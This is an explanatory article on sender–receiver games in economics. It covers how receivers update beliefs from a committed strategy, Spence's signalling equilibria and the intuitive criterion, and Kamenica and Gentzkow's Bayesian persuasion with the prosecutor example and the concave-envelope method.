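# How receivers infer a sender's state from a committed strategy

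## Senders, receivers and commitment

A sender–receiver game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties with different information. The sender learns a fact that matters to both. The receiver sees only what the sender says or does, draws a conclusion about the fact, and makes a choice that affects both. Economists and political scientists use these games to study advertising, lobbying, hiring and courtrooms, and biologists use them to study the displays animals use to show strength or hunger.

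In a game with *commitment*, the sender chooses a rule for what to do in each case before learning the fact, whereas in most sender-receiver games it learns the fact first and then decides what to say. The receiver sees the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it after learning the fact. The receiver can then use the rule to interpret what the sender does, and a sender that understands this will choose the rule with the receiver's inference in mind.

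### The players and what they know

Suppose an adviser will find out whether a proposed policy would help the economy, and a minister must decide whether to adopt it. The adviser is the sender and the minister is the receiver. The *state*, written θ, is the fact that payoffs depend on and that the receiver doesn't know. Here, it is whether the policy would help. When the state is a trait of the sender, such as a worker's ability, game theorists often call it the sender's *type*.

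Both parties start from the same *prior*, p(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible state. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which made commitment a standard tool in economics, also requires the prior to give every state a probability above zero. Sharing a prior is a substantial assumption because it rules out disagreement from different starting opinions. If the adviser and the minister end up with different beliefs, one of them must have seen something that the other has not.

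The sender's *strategy*, π(m | θ), gives the probability that the sender says or does m when the state is θ. For example, the adviser might always recommend the policy when it would help, and recommend it one time in five when it would not. A recommendation is a *message*, which has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. A worker who pays for a degree, or a firm that cuts its price, takes an *action*, which changes payoffs directly and also carries information.

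On seeing m, the receiver uses Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence) to replace the prior with a *posterior*, and then picks a *response*. A rational receiver picks the response with the highest expected payoff under the posterior. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, works this out for two states. Let q be the posterior probability that the policy would help. If the minister can only adopt or reject, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, adopting is best when q is at least 1/2. Suppose instead that the minister can choose any degree of support r between 0 and 1, and loses (1 − r)² if the policy would help and r² if it would not. The expected loss is then

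q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²,

which is smallest at r = q. Support rises in step with belief. Under the adopt-or-reject choice, by contrast, the minister's belief can climb from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the decision at all. At exactly q = 1/2 the minister has no reason to prefer either course, and Kamenica and Gentzkow break such ties in the sender's favour.

Economists do not use these words uniformly. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the sender's whole strategy a "signal" and the receiver's response an "action", while others use "signal" for one particular thing the sender does.

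### Two orders of moves

| Stage | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender fixes a strategy and the receiver observes it | Chance draws the state from the prior and the sender learns it |
| 2 | Chance draws the state from the prior | The sender chooses freely among the available messages or actions |
| 3 | The strategy produces a message or action, with the probabilities it gives for that state | The receiver sees the choice and updates, using a conjecture about the sender's strategy |
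| 4 | The receiver sees the result, updates using the known strategy, and responds | The receiver responds |

The sender has a strategy with or without commitment. Without commitment, the strategy only describes what the sender would do in each state. The receiver never sees it and has to infer it from the sender's motives.

Suppose the adviser wants the policy adopted whatever its merits, and has just learned that it would not help. Without commitment, the adviser can recommend it anyway, and the minister knows this. An adviser bound by the one-in-five rule would be just as tempted to recommend it, but four times in five the rule produces a warning that the adviser cannot change.

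The two orders give the sender different problems to solve. Write v for the sender's payoff. When the sender commits to messages, the task is to choose the whole strategy π so as to maximise

Σ p(θ) π(m | θ) v(r_π(m), θ),

summed over all states and messages. The subscript on r_π matters: if the sender changes the strategy, the receiver sees the change and interprets every message differently. A sender without commitment faces a separate problem in each state, which is to find the message m that maximises v(r(m), θ). The function r now carries no subscript, because the receiver's way of interpreting messages rests on a conjecture that a secret change of plan cannot alter. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about language: a committed sender, in choosing the strategy, settles what each message means.

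A sender can commit to a strategy without ever learning the state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the outcome in full, so the prosecutor never knows more than the judge. The same mathematics describes a school that knows its pupils' exact marks but has committed to a coarse grading scale. In both cases the receiver knows π and sees m but not θ.

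### Four families of model

Little organizes the theory of persuasion around the problem that talk can fail to inform the receiver when the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Suppose such a sender wants the same response in every state. If one message earned a better response than the others, the sender would send it in every state. The receiver would then learn nothing from that message, so it could not earn a better response. Each of the main families of model avoids this problem by changing something about the situation.

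In *cheap talk*, messages don't directly affect payoffs, can't be verified, and are chosen after the sender knows the state. The sender's and receiver's interests conflict only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the founding model, in which the sender privately observes a number and sends a message about it, and the receiver then makes a choice that determines the welfare of both. Little's two-state version shows why shared interests matter. In it, the sender puts weight b on getting a favourable response and weight 1 − b on the receiver's payoff. If the receiver believes whatever the sender says, the sender gains b and loses 1 − b by lying about bad news, so honesty is at least as good for the sender as lying when b is at most 1/2.

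In models of *disclosure*, the sender may be vague or silent but may not state a falsehood, because the receiver can check. In Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce may say nothing, or say that it weighs at least half an ounce, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. A warranty can enforce this rule, since the buyer may return a stone that turns out lighter than the seller stated. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any. Both papers treat a report as a set of possibilities that must contain the truth. The set may hold only the true value, which is full disclosure, or every conceivable value, which amounts to silence.

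In *costly signalling*, the sender takes an action whose cost depends on the state. The classic case is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot observe a worker's productivity before hiring but can observe education, which takes money, time and effort to acquire. Spence's critical assumption is that education costs less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, everyone facing a given wage schedule would choose the same amount, and employers could learn nothing from it. A *signalling game* is any game in which an informed sender chooses an action and the receiver responds to it.

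In *Bayesian persuasion*, the family of models that grew from Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, messages are as free as in cheap talk and the two parties' interests may conflict completely. Unlike in cheap talk, the sender fixes the strategy before the state is known, and the receiver gets a truthful report of what the strategy produced. Little prefers the name "persuasion with commitment", since the receivers in the other three families are just as Bayesian.

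| Family | Can the sender commit? | Does the message or action cost anything, or can the receiver verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk (Crawford and Sobel) | No | Free and unverifiable |
| Disclosure (Grossman; Milgrom) | No | Free; the receiver can verify it |
| Costly signalling (Spence) | No | Costly, at a price that varies with the state |
| Bayesian persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | Yes | Free; the receiver sees the true output of a known strategy |

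Some models fall between the table's rows. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik lets the sender state falsehoods but imposes a penalty that grows with the distance from the truth. This puts the model between those where lying has no penalty and those where disclosures are verified. No row combines commitment with actions that affect payoffs, but Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2023) do so in *Signaling with Commitment*. They take the standard signalling game and let the sender choose, before learning the state, the probability of each action in each state.

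### Equilibrium, pooling and separating

Without commitment, each side's best choice depends on a guess about the other. The sender needs to know how the receiver will interpret a message, and the receiver needs to know when the sender would send it. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which these guesses fit together. Little states it as three requirements:

1. In every state, the sender's choice is the best available, given how the receiver responds.
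2. After every message or action, the receiver's response is the best available, given the receiver's posterior.
3. The posterior follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

Spence's numerical example shows how the requirements depend on one another. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer pays each worker their expected productivity. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1. A less productive worker who bought 1.5 units would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get with no education. A more productive worker who bought 1.5 units would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers therefore buy education,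 and hiring never contradicts the employer's beliefs. Spence, writing before the modern definition was in use, called such beliefs self-confirming. Beliefs with any other threshold between 1 and 2 would also be self-confirming.

This equilibrium is *separating*, meaning that the sender does something different in each state, so the receiver can deduce the state exactly. Under a *pooling* strategy, the sender does the same thing in every state, and the posterior equals the prior. Spence's labour market also has a pooling equilibrium. Suppose half the workers belong to each group and the employer regards education as uninformative. The employer then pays everyone a wage equal to the average productivity, 1.5, whatever their schooling, so nobody acquires education and the employer never sees evidence that it is informative. Under a *partially pooling* strategy, the receiver learns something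 about the state but does not always learn it fully. An example is the adviser's strategy of always recommending a good policy and recommending a bad one a fifth of the time.

The third requirement holds only "wherever the rule applies", and Bayes' rule does not apply to actions that no sender takes. In the pooling case no worker buys education, so using the rule to form beliefs about educated workers would mean dividing by zero. The definition lets the employer believe anything about them, so one game can have many different equilibria.

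The second requirement rules out some of the stranger equilibria. Milgrom describes one in which the buyer decides to ignore anything the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. This is a Nash equilibrium, the basic solution concept of game theory, because neither could gain by changing strategy alone. But it requires the buyer to ignore even a precise, verified report that bears on the purchase. Milgrom therefore rejects it and uses a solution concept that requires the buyer to act on what the report reveals.

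Under commitment, the sender's strategy is public, so the receiver has a definite best response to each message under any strategy the sender might choose. The sender compares strategies given those responses and chooses the best one for itself. This rules out "babbling" equilibria, in which the receiver ignores messages because they are random, leaving the sender no reason to make them informative. Pooling and separating still describe what the sender has chosen, but a committed sender can choose either, or something in between, even where it would be tempted to deviate after learning the state.

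### Where the commitment model came from

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the mathematics before the economics was developed, in reports written between 1966 and 1968 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The reports appeared as a book only in 1995. They studied two players who play the same game repeatedly. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, a later study in that tradition, restates the set-up, in which one player knows which of two states is true and the other starts with only a prior. The informed player faces a dilemma because using this knowledge reveals it to the other player.

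Kamenica and Gentzkow explain how Aumann and Maschler's game relates to persuasion, although nobody in the game makes an announcement or signs a contract. Because the players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds, a few early moves do not affect that average, and the informed player can use those moves purely as messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that Aumann and Maschler's focus on Nash equilibria implicitly allows for commitment, which makes the two problems mathematically analogous.

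In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), Brocas and Carrillo study how much power a person gains solely from deciding when to stop looking for evidence. In their model, a leader and a decision-maker share a prior over two states. The leader can request one more piece of imperfect evidence at a time, at no cost, and both see each result as it arrives. When the leader stops, the decision-maker chooses among three responses, which the leader ranks in the same order whatever the state. Because the leader has no private information, stopping reveals nothing more about the state. Brocas and Carrillo stress the contrast with a sender who is known to be withholding something, whose silence is itself evidence. *Too Much Information?* (2008), the University of Southern California's press release on the published version, gives the example of a drug company that must make all its studies public and, after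 reassuring early trials, decides not to run any more.

In *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Rayo and Segal (2010) gave the state two dimensions. The sender draws a "prospect" defined by its profitability to the sender and its relevance to the receiver. The receiver sees only what the sender's disclosure rule reveals, infers the prospect's likely relevance, and accepts if that exceeds the value of their time or other opportunities. An advertiser choosing how to label its offers faces this kind of problem.

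Kamenica and Gentzkow dropped the special structure and allowed arbitrary preferences that could vary with the state. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris place Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, along with those of Brocas and Carrillo and of Rayo and Segal, within a wider field that also covers settings with many receivers. By Little's count, within about a decade Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper was cited more each year than Crawford and Sobel's. Little is not convinced that this popularity reflects explanatory success. He regards the insights from commitment models as mainly technical, and thinks the other families of models better fit most of what researchers have observed about election campaigns, partisan media and lobbying.

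## How a receiver infers the state from a known strategy

Suppose a seller will inspect a product and then label it H or L. The product is good with probability 0.4. The seller has published a labelling rule and cannot depart from it. Under this rule, a good product gets H with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Out of 100 products, a buyer should expect 40 good ones, of which 36 are labelled H, and 60 bad ones, of which 18 are labelled H. So 36 of the 54 products labelled H are good, and a buyer who sees H should put the probability that the product is good at 2/3. Only 4 of the 46 products labelled L are good, so a buyer who sees L should lower the probability to about 0.087.

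Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any number of states. If the sender says or does m, the posterior probability of state θ is

q(θ | m) = π(m | θ) p(θ) / Σ π(m | θ′) p(θ′),

where the sum runs over every state θ′. The top line is the probability that the state is θ and the sender does m. The bottom line is the probability that the sender does m at all. The formula is the same whether m is a free label or a costly action such as a price cut. Costs influence which strategy a sender will choose, but a receiver who already knows the strategy can ignore them when working out the state.

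With two states it is often easier to work with odds:

odds after m = prior odds × π(m | good) / π(m | bad).

The prior odds that the product is good are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. A good product is three times as likely as a bad one to get H, so seeing H raises the odds to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 2/3. The likelihoods of H affect the buyer's belief only through their ratio, so if the seller used H a tenth as often for both kinds of product, a buyer who saw H would have the same belief.

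Now suppose the seller raises the probability that a bad product gets H from 0.3 to 0.6. A good product is then only 1.5 times as likely as a bad one to get H, so the odds after H come to 1 and the posterior falls to 0.5. The product and its label may be the same as before, but the label means something different because the strategy has changed. The posterior after L also changes, rising from 0.087 to 0.143, because fewer bad products now get L.

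### Posteriors must average to the prior

Under the original rule, the buyer's posterior is 2/3 with probability 0.54 and about 0.087 with probability 0.46. Weighted by these probabilities, the posteriors average to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property *Bayes plausibility*.

Every strategy has this property. Write P(m) for the overall probability of m, which is the bottom line of Bayes' rule. Multiplying both sides of the rule by P(m) gives

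P(m) q(θ | m) = π(m | θ) p(θ).

Summing this equation over every m gives the average posterior probability of θ on the left. On the right, the probabilities π(m | θ) sum to 1 because the strategy produces some m in every state, which leaves p(θ).

A seller therefore cannot make a well-informed buyer more optimistic on average. If the prior is 0.4, no labelling rule can produce only the posteriors 0.5 and 0.7, because both are above the prior. This also limits how often good news can arrive. If H raises the buyer's belief to 2/3, it can occur at most 0.4 ÷ 2/3 = 60 per cent of the time, because the other posteriors cannot be below zero.

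The converse also holds: any set of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some strategy. Suppose the sender wants the posterior q(θ | m) to arise with probability τ(m). Kamenica and Gentzkow give the strategy that does it:

π(m | θ) = q(θ | m) τ(m) / p(θ).

For each state θ, the strategy's probabilities sum to 1 over m, as required, because the chosen posteriors average to p(θ), making the total p(θ)/p(θ) = 1. The strategy also produces the right beliefs under Bayes' rule. The joint probability of θ and m is q(θ | m)τ(m), and dividing it by the overall probability of m, τ(m), gives q(θ | m). The prior must give every state a probability above zero because the strategy's formula divides by p(θ).

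Suppose the seller wants posteriors of 0 and 2/3 from the prior of 0.4. The higher one must arise with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The formula then gives

π(H | good) = (2/3 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 1,

π(H | bad) = (1/3 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 1/3.

The seller should label every good product H, along with a third of the bad ones.

| Probability of H if good | Probability of H if bad | How often H occurs | Posterior after H | Posterior after L |
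|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.667 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

H is equally convincing under the first and third rules, but the third sends it more often because it never sends L for a good product. A committed sender can therefore choose the posteriors first and then work out the strategy. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this to find the best attainable payoff by graphing the concave envelope of the sender's payoff (the lowest concave curve on or above it).

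Bayes plausibility holds only if the receiver is right about the sender's strategy. Suppose the seller has secretly switched to the second rule and buyers still believe in the first. Their belief rises to 2/3 when they see H, which now happens 72 per cent of the time, and falls to 0.087 otherwise. Their average belief is about 0.504, well above the true 0.4. A receiver who has to estimate the strategy from experience can make this kind of mistake.

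### Guessing the strategy

Without a published rule, the buyer has to guess the seller's strategy, and in equilibrium the seller's best reply to that guess must be the strategy the buyer guessed. Suppose labels are free and the seller always gains when the buyer's belief rises. If the buyer guessed the 0.9 and 0.3 rule, the seller would label everything H, so that rule can't be an equilibrium. Labeling everything H can be one, as long as seeing L would leave the buyer's belief no higher than 0.4.

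Spence described the process as a feedback loop. An employer's beliefs about education determine the wages it offers, and those wages determine how much education workers get. After hiring workers, the employer learns how productive they are and revises its beliefs about education, unless those beliefs are self-confirming.

In equilibrium the guess is correct, so Bayes plausibility still holds, but the sender's incentives restrict the posteriors further. Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025), in *A belief-based approach to signaling*, work out this restriction for signalling games in general. A sender type that sometimes sends one signal and sometimes another must get the same payoff from both, or it would always send the better one. Under the 0.9 and 0.3 rule, good and bad products both sometimes get each label, so without commitment the seller would have to be indifferent between H and L whether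 the product is good or bad. A committed seller can use the rule without being indifferent.

### Many equilibria in Spence's labour market

Even with these restrictions, many different guesses can remain open to a receiver. In Spence's example, workers produce 1 or 2, and e units of education cost them e or e/2 respectively. The prior probability of high productivity is 0.4 here. The employer pays a worker's expected productivity, which is 1 + q if the employer thinks the worker is highly productive with probability q.

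Any threshold e* from 1 to 2 can separate the types, because the less productive workers would also meet a threshold below 1 and the more productive workers would not meet one above 2. Raising the threshold within that range makes the more productive workers spend more money and effort but doesn't sort workers any better.

Workers can also keep getting education that reveals nothing about their productivity. Suppose the employer thinks that anyone with less education than e* has low productivity, and that reaching e* is no evidence either way. Workers who reach e* earn the average productivity, 1.4, and the rest earn 1. If e* is no more than 0.4, both types will choose to reach it. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable entrance requirement that gives the employer no information and serves no function.

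| Equilibrium | Less productive worker keeps | More productive worker keeps | Average over both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating, e* = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Separating, e* = 1.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| Pooling on no education | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pooling on e* = 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

Spence used the multiplicity of equilibria to explain how two groups with identical abilities and costs could fare differently. An employer who can see a worker's sex might apply one education threshold to men and another to women. If the thresholds are 1.1 and 1.9 units, a highly productive man keeps 1.45 after the cost of education and a highly productive woman keeps 1.05. Both thresholds match what the employer observes, since every man with 1.1 units and every woman with 1.9 turns out to be highly productive. A woman with 1.5 units would earn the low wage and a man with 1.5 the high one, but in equilibrium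 nobody gets 1.5 units, so the employer never tests the difference.

### Beliefs after unexpected actions

These equilibria all depend on what the employer would believe about a worker who did something that no worker does in equilibrium. Bayes' rule does not determine these beliefs, so the modeller has to assume them. Spence accepted that they are confirmed only in a "somewhat degenerate" sense, because the employer never sees evidence against them.

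The assumption matters more for actions that directly change payoffs than for cheap-talk messages, which don't. Koessler and colleagues point out that a receiver can treat an unexpected cheap-talk message as if it were one of the expected ones, so the sender gains nothing by sending it. The receiver may not be able to remove the sender's gain from an unexpected action this way, because the action itself changes payoffs. An equilibrium therefore requires that, for each unused action, the receiver could hold some belief that leads to a response bad enough to deter every type of sender from taking it.

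Economists have tried to narrow down which of these beliefs are reasonable. The best-known attempt is the *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets it out in two steps:

1. Take an unexpected action and find the types that could gain from it if the receiver drew the most favourable conclusion possible. Rule out all the others.
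2. Ask whether any remaining type would gain from the action even under the least favourable belief about the types that remain. If so, reject the equilibrium.

This test rules out the separating equilibrium at 1.8 units. Suppose a worker turns up with 1.2 units instead. A less productive worker could get at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is worse than the 1 available with no education. A more productive worker could get 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is better than the 1.1 she gets in equilibrium. The employer should therefore conclude that the worker is highly productive and pay 2, which gives more productive workers a reason to deviate. The same argument removes every separating equilibrium except the one with the least education, at e* = 1. It also removes pooling on no education. With a pooling wage of 1.4, a less productive worker who acquired 0.8 units could get at most 1.2, but a more productive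 one could get 1.6. Noldeke and van Damme (1990), who credit Cho and Kreps with the first complete game-theoretic analysis of Spence's model, also report that only the best separating equilibrium is "intuitive".

The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected to this reasoning, and Zeng shows why with a case in which only 2 per cent of workers are less productive. If nobody buys education, everyone earns 1.98. The intuitive criterion still selects the separating equilibrium, where the less productive keep 1 and the more productive keep 1.5, so everyone is worse off. The criterion rejects pooling on the assumption that a worker with, say, 0.03 units of education must be highly productive, because a less productive worker would not give up 1.98 to get 1.97. But if the productive workers all buy 0.03 units, having no education marks a worker as unproductive and the wage for it drops to 1. The less productive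 workers would then want 0.03 units as well. An employer who anticipated this would pay only 1.98 for 0.03 units, and the productive workers would have no reason to buy them.

The criterion is flawed because it changes the employer's belief about the unexpected action but not the belief about the expected one. Zeng's proposal compares whole equilibria instead. In this two-type model, it selects the outcome that is better for the more productive worker, which is separation when less productive workers are the majority and pooling otherwise. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) still present the intuitive criterion and related refinements as important despite Stiglitz's critique. They also mention that the problem can be avoided by assuming the receiver observes actions with some noise, so that every observation has a positive probability and Bayes' rule always applies.

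Fudenberg and He (2016), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, ask instead what receivers would come to believe if senders sometimes experimented. In their introductory example, a sender of high or low type can stay out, which gives both sides zero, or enter and face a receiver who responds favourably or unfavourably. From entering, the high type gets 2 if the response is favourable and −2 if it is unfavourable, while the low type gets 1 or −3. The receiver prefers the favourable response if the chance that an entrant is high exceeds 1/3. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the receiver would assume that an entrant was probably low. This assumption is odd because the high type gets more from entering than the low type does, whatever the response. The equilibrium still passes the intuitive criterion, because either type could gain from entering if the receiver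 responded favourably.

Fudenberg and He then let the players meet repeatedly and learn from what they see. Impatient, initially pessimistic senders never enter, so nobody learns anything and the odd equilibrium lasts. Patient senders experiment with entering, and the high type keeps trying at least as long as the low type. The receiver eventually learns that entrants are likely enough to be the high type and starts responding favourably. Learning gives a firmer basis for beliefs about rare actions than asking what seems intuitive, though it depends on senders being patient enough to experiment.

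### What commitment changes

A receiver who can see a binding strategy does not have to guess the strategy or interpret unexpected actions. If the strategy gives an action zero probability in every state, the sender cannot take it. If the sender commits instead to a strategy that uses the action, the receiver sees that strategy before the action occurs, and the action then has a positive probability. In Spence's market, the employer's low opinion of workers with 1.2 units of education can sustain an equilibrium only because a worker could arrive with 1.2 units without first announcing a strategy that includes it.

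The effect on Spence's worker is drastic. Suppose the worker commits to an education plan before learning whether their productivity is 1 or 2, and the employer sees the plan. The plan may be as informative as the worker likes. Whatever it is, the worker's expected wage is

Σ P(e) (1 + q(e)) = 1 + Σ P(e) q(e) = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4,

where q(e) is the posterior probability of high productivity after e units. The last step is Bayes plausibility. No plan can raise the average wage above 1.4, and any plan that includes education has a cost, so the best plan is to buy none. Separating at one unit would bring 1.2 on average, because four times in ten the worker would spend 0.5 to move wages from one possible future self to the other.

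A worker who already knew their type might not prefer the plan of buying no education. At this prior, a highly productive worker nets 1.5 in the least-cost separating equilibrium but only 1.4 under that plan. The plan therefore has to bind workers even after they learn that they are highly productive. Spence noticed that when the two groups are of equal size, even the productive workers would do at least as well if nobody signalled, but no individual can bring that about alone.

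The result depends on wages rising in a straight line with the employer's belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that revealing nothing is optimal whenever the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's beliefs. A straight line is the borderline case, in which information neither helps nor hurts the sender on average, so the best plan depends only on the cost of education. Suppose instead that the employer offers a job worth 1 to anyone whose probability of high productivity is at least 2/3, and nothing to anyone else. With no education, the probability stays at 0.4 and the worker gets nothing. A committed worker could plan to always buy 0.01 units of education if highly productive, and to buy them a third of the time if not. The posterior after 0.01 units would be 2/3, so the worker would get the job 60 per cent of the time at almost no cost. Without commitment, the less productive worker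 would buy the 0.01 units every time, the posterior would fall back to 0.4, and the employer would hire nobody.

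## Bayesian persuasion, or commitment to costless messages

A worker who plans to buy 0.01 units of education is using it almost purely as a message. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, messages are costless, and the sender chooses only how informative they will be. In their leading example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and must report it in full.

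Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" report. The judge's posterior probability of guilt after this report is 0.5, and she convicts all 60. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them.

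No investigation can lead the judge to convict more than 60 per cent of defendants. She convicts only when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and her posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so the maximum is 0.3 ÷ 0.5. This result barely depends on her willingness to convict at exactly 0.5. If the investigation reported "guilty" for 42 per cent of innocent defendants instead of 3/7 (about 43 per cent), her posterior after a "guilty" report would be 0.505, and she would convict 59.4 per cent of defendants.

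The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She still convicts 60 per cent of defendants, because her posterior probability of 0.5 that each of them is guilty already takes both facts into account. The prosecutor's motives explain why he chose this investigation, but she can see its error rates and he cannot hide the result. She might wish to punish him for choosing such a weak test, but the investigation is over by the time she decides. Out of 100 defendants, acquitting those 60 would produce 30 wrong verdicts, the same number as convicting them.

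The receiver would do better if she could commit too. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that she could then threaten to choose the action the sender likes least whenever she was left in any doubt. If a judge committed to acquitting unless she was certain of guilt, the prosecutor could do no better than to reveal everything.

### Finding the best strategy with the concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for solving such problems is easiest to see with two states, where a single number q describes the posterior.

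1. For every posterior q, find the receiver's best response r(q) and the sender's expected payoff from it, w(q) = Σ q(θ) v(r(q), θ). Plot w against q.
2. Draw the concave envelope of w, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph.
3. Read the height of the envelope at the prior, which is the best payoff the sender can get. If the envelope touches the graph there, the sender can do no better than reveal nothing. If the envelope lies above the graph, it is a straight line at that point, and the ends of the line mark the posteriors that the sender should produce.
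4. Find the weights that make these posteriors average to the prior, and recover the strategy from π(m | θ) = q(θ | m) τ(m) / p(θ).

The method works because the sender's expected payoff from a strategy is a weighted average of heights on the graph. If a strategy produces posteriors q₁ and q₂ with probabilities τ and 1 − τ, the sender expects τw(q₁) + (1 − τ)w(q₂). This is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. Any line that joins two points on the graph and passes over the prior corresponds to some strategy, and the envelope's height at the prior is the highest such a line can reach there.

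For the prosecutor, w is 0 at posteriors below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The envelope follows the line 2q up to q = 0.5 and then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which comes from putting weight 0.4 on the posterior 0 and weight 0.6 on the posterior 0.5. A "guilty" report produces the posterior 0.5, so an innocent defendant gets one with probability (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives an example in which the receiver has three responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. She chooses the response worth 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, the one worth 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the one worth 3 if it is above 2/3. If she breaks ties in the sender's favour, the concave envelope of the sender's payoff joins the points (0, 0), (1/3, 2) and (2/3, 3) and is flat after that.

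| Prior probability of the good state | Payoff from revealing nothing | Payoff from revealing everything | Best payoff | Best posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 and 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.8 (reveal nothing) |

At a prior of 0.5, the sender does better with silence than with full disclosure, and better still with a noisy message. The sender should send the more favourable message two-thirds of the time in the good state and one-third of the time in the bad state, so neither message reveals the state with certainty.

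With more than three states, the graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief has too many dimensions to draw. If the states are numbers and the payoff depends only on the receiver's expectation of the state, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that one can plot the payoff against this expectation instead. The sender can gain exactly when the concave envelope of the new graph lies above it at the prior expectation. But the height of this envelope may overstate the best payoff. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver's response equals the expected state, and the sender gets the square of the response. The envelope has a height of 1 everywhere, but the sender's best strategy, which is to reveal the state, earns only 2/3 on average because the payoff is 0 when the state is 0.

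### Why recommendations are enough

An investigation could produce a hundred different reports, but the prosecutor needs only two, one for each verdict. Suppose one report raises the probability of guilt to 0.6 and another raises it to 0.9, and the judge convicts after either. If the prosecutor replaced both with a single message, "convict", the judge's posterior would lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and she would still convict.

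The same step works for any strategy. The sender can replace all the messages that lead to a given response with a single recommendation to make that response. The response was best for the receiver after each of those messages, so it is also best when she knows only that one of them would have been sent. She follows the recommendation, and each response occurs in each state as often as before. The sender therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has responses. It can search over the probabilities of each recommendation in each state, subject to the obedience constraint that following each recommendation is best for the receiver.

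Bergemann and Morris list this argument's assumptions: the sender can choose any information structure, using information costs nothing, there is only one sender, and the setting is static. The argument also depends on the receiver's preferences. In *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025) consider receivers whose choice depends only on their posterior and their own tastes. They prove that recommendations are enough if and only if, for each response, the set of posteriors at which it is best is convex. This means that a response that is best at two posteriors is also best at every posterior between them.

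A receiver who maximises expected payoff always meets this condition, because the expected payoff from each response is linear in q. A receiver who values certainty for its own sake may not meet it. Suppose one response gives her 1/4 − q(1 − q), which rises as she becomes surer of the state, and the other always gives her 0.1. At posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, the first response gives her 0.16, so she chooses it. If the sender merged the two messages that produce these posteriors, her posterior might be 0.5, where the first response gives her 0, so she would switch to the other.

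### When the sender gains and how much it reveals

The prosecutor benefits from an investigation because the judge already acquits at a belief of 0.3, so only evidence of guilt can change her verdict. Even a weak investigation would help him. If it proved guilt for one guilty defendant in twenty and otherwise found nothing, the judge would convict 1.5 per cent of all defendants. Her belief about the rest would fall from 0.3 to 0.289, and she would still acquit them.

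Kamenica and Gentzkow generalise this reasoning. The sender can gain only if there is some belief that it would rather share, if it held it, than let the receiver act on the prior. If such a belief exists, and the receiver strictly prefers her default response at the prior, the sender does gain. It can sometimes produce the belief it wants to share, and balance this with a slightly worse belief that leaves her response unchanged. With finitely many responses, the receiver strictly prefers one response at almost every prior, but the sender's gain can become arbitrarily small as the number of responses grows.

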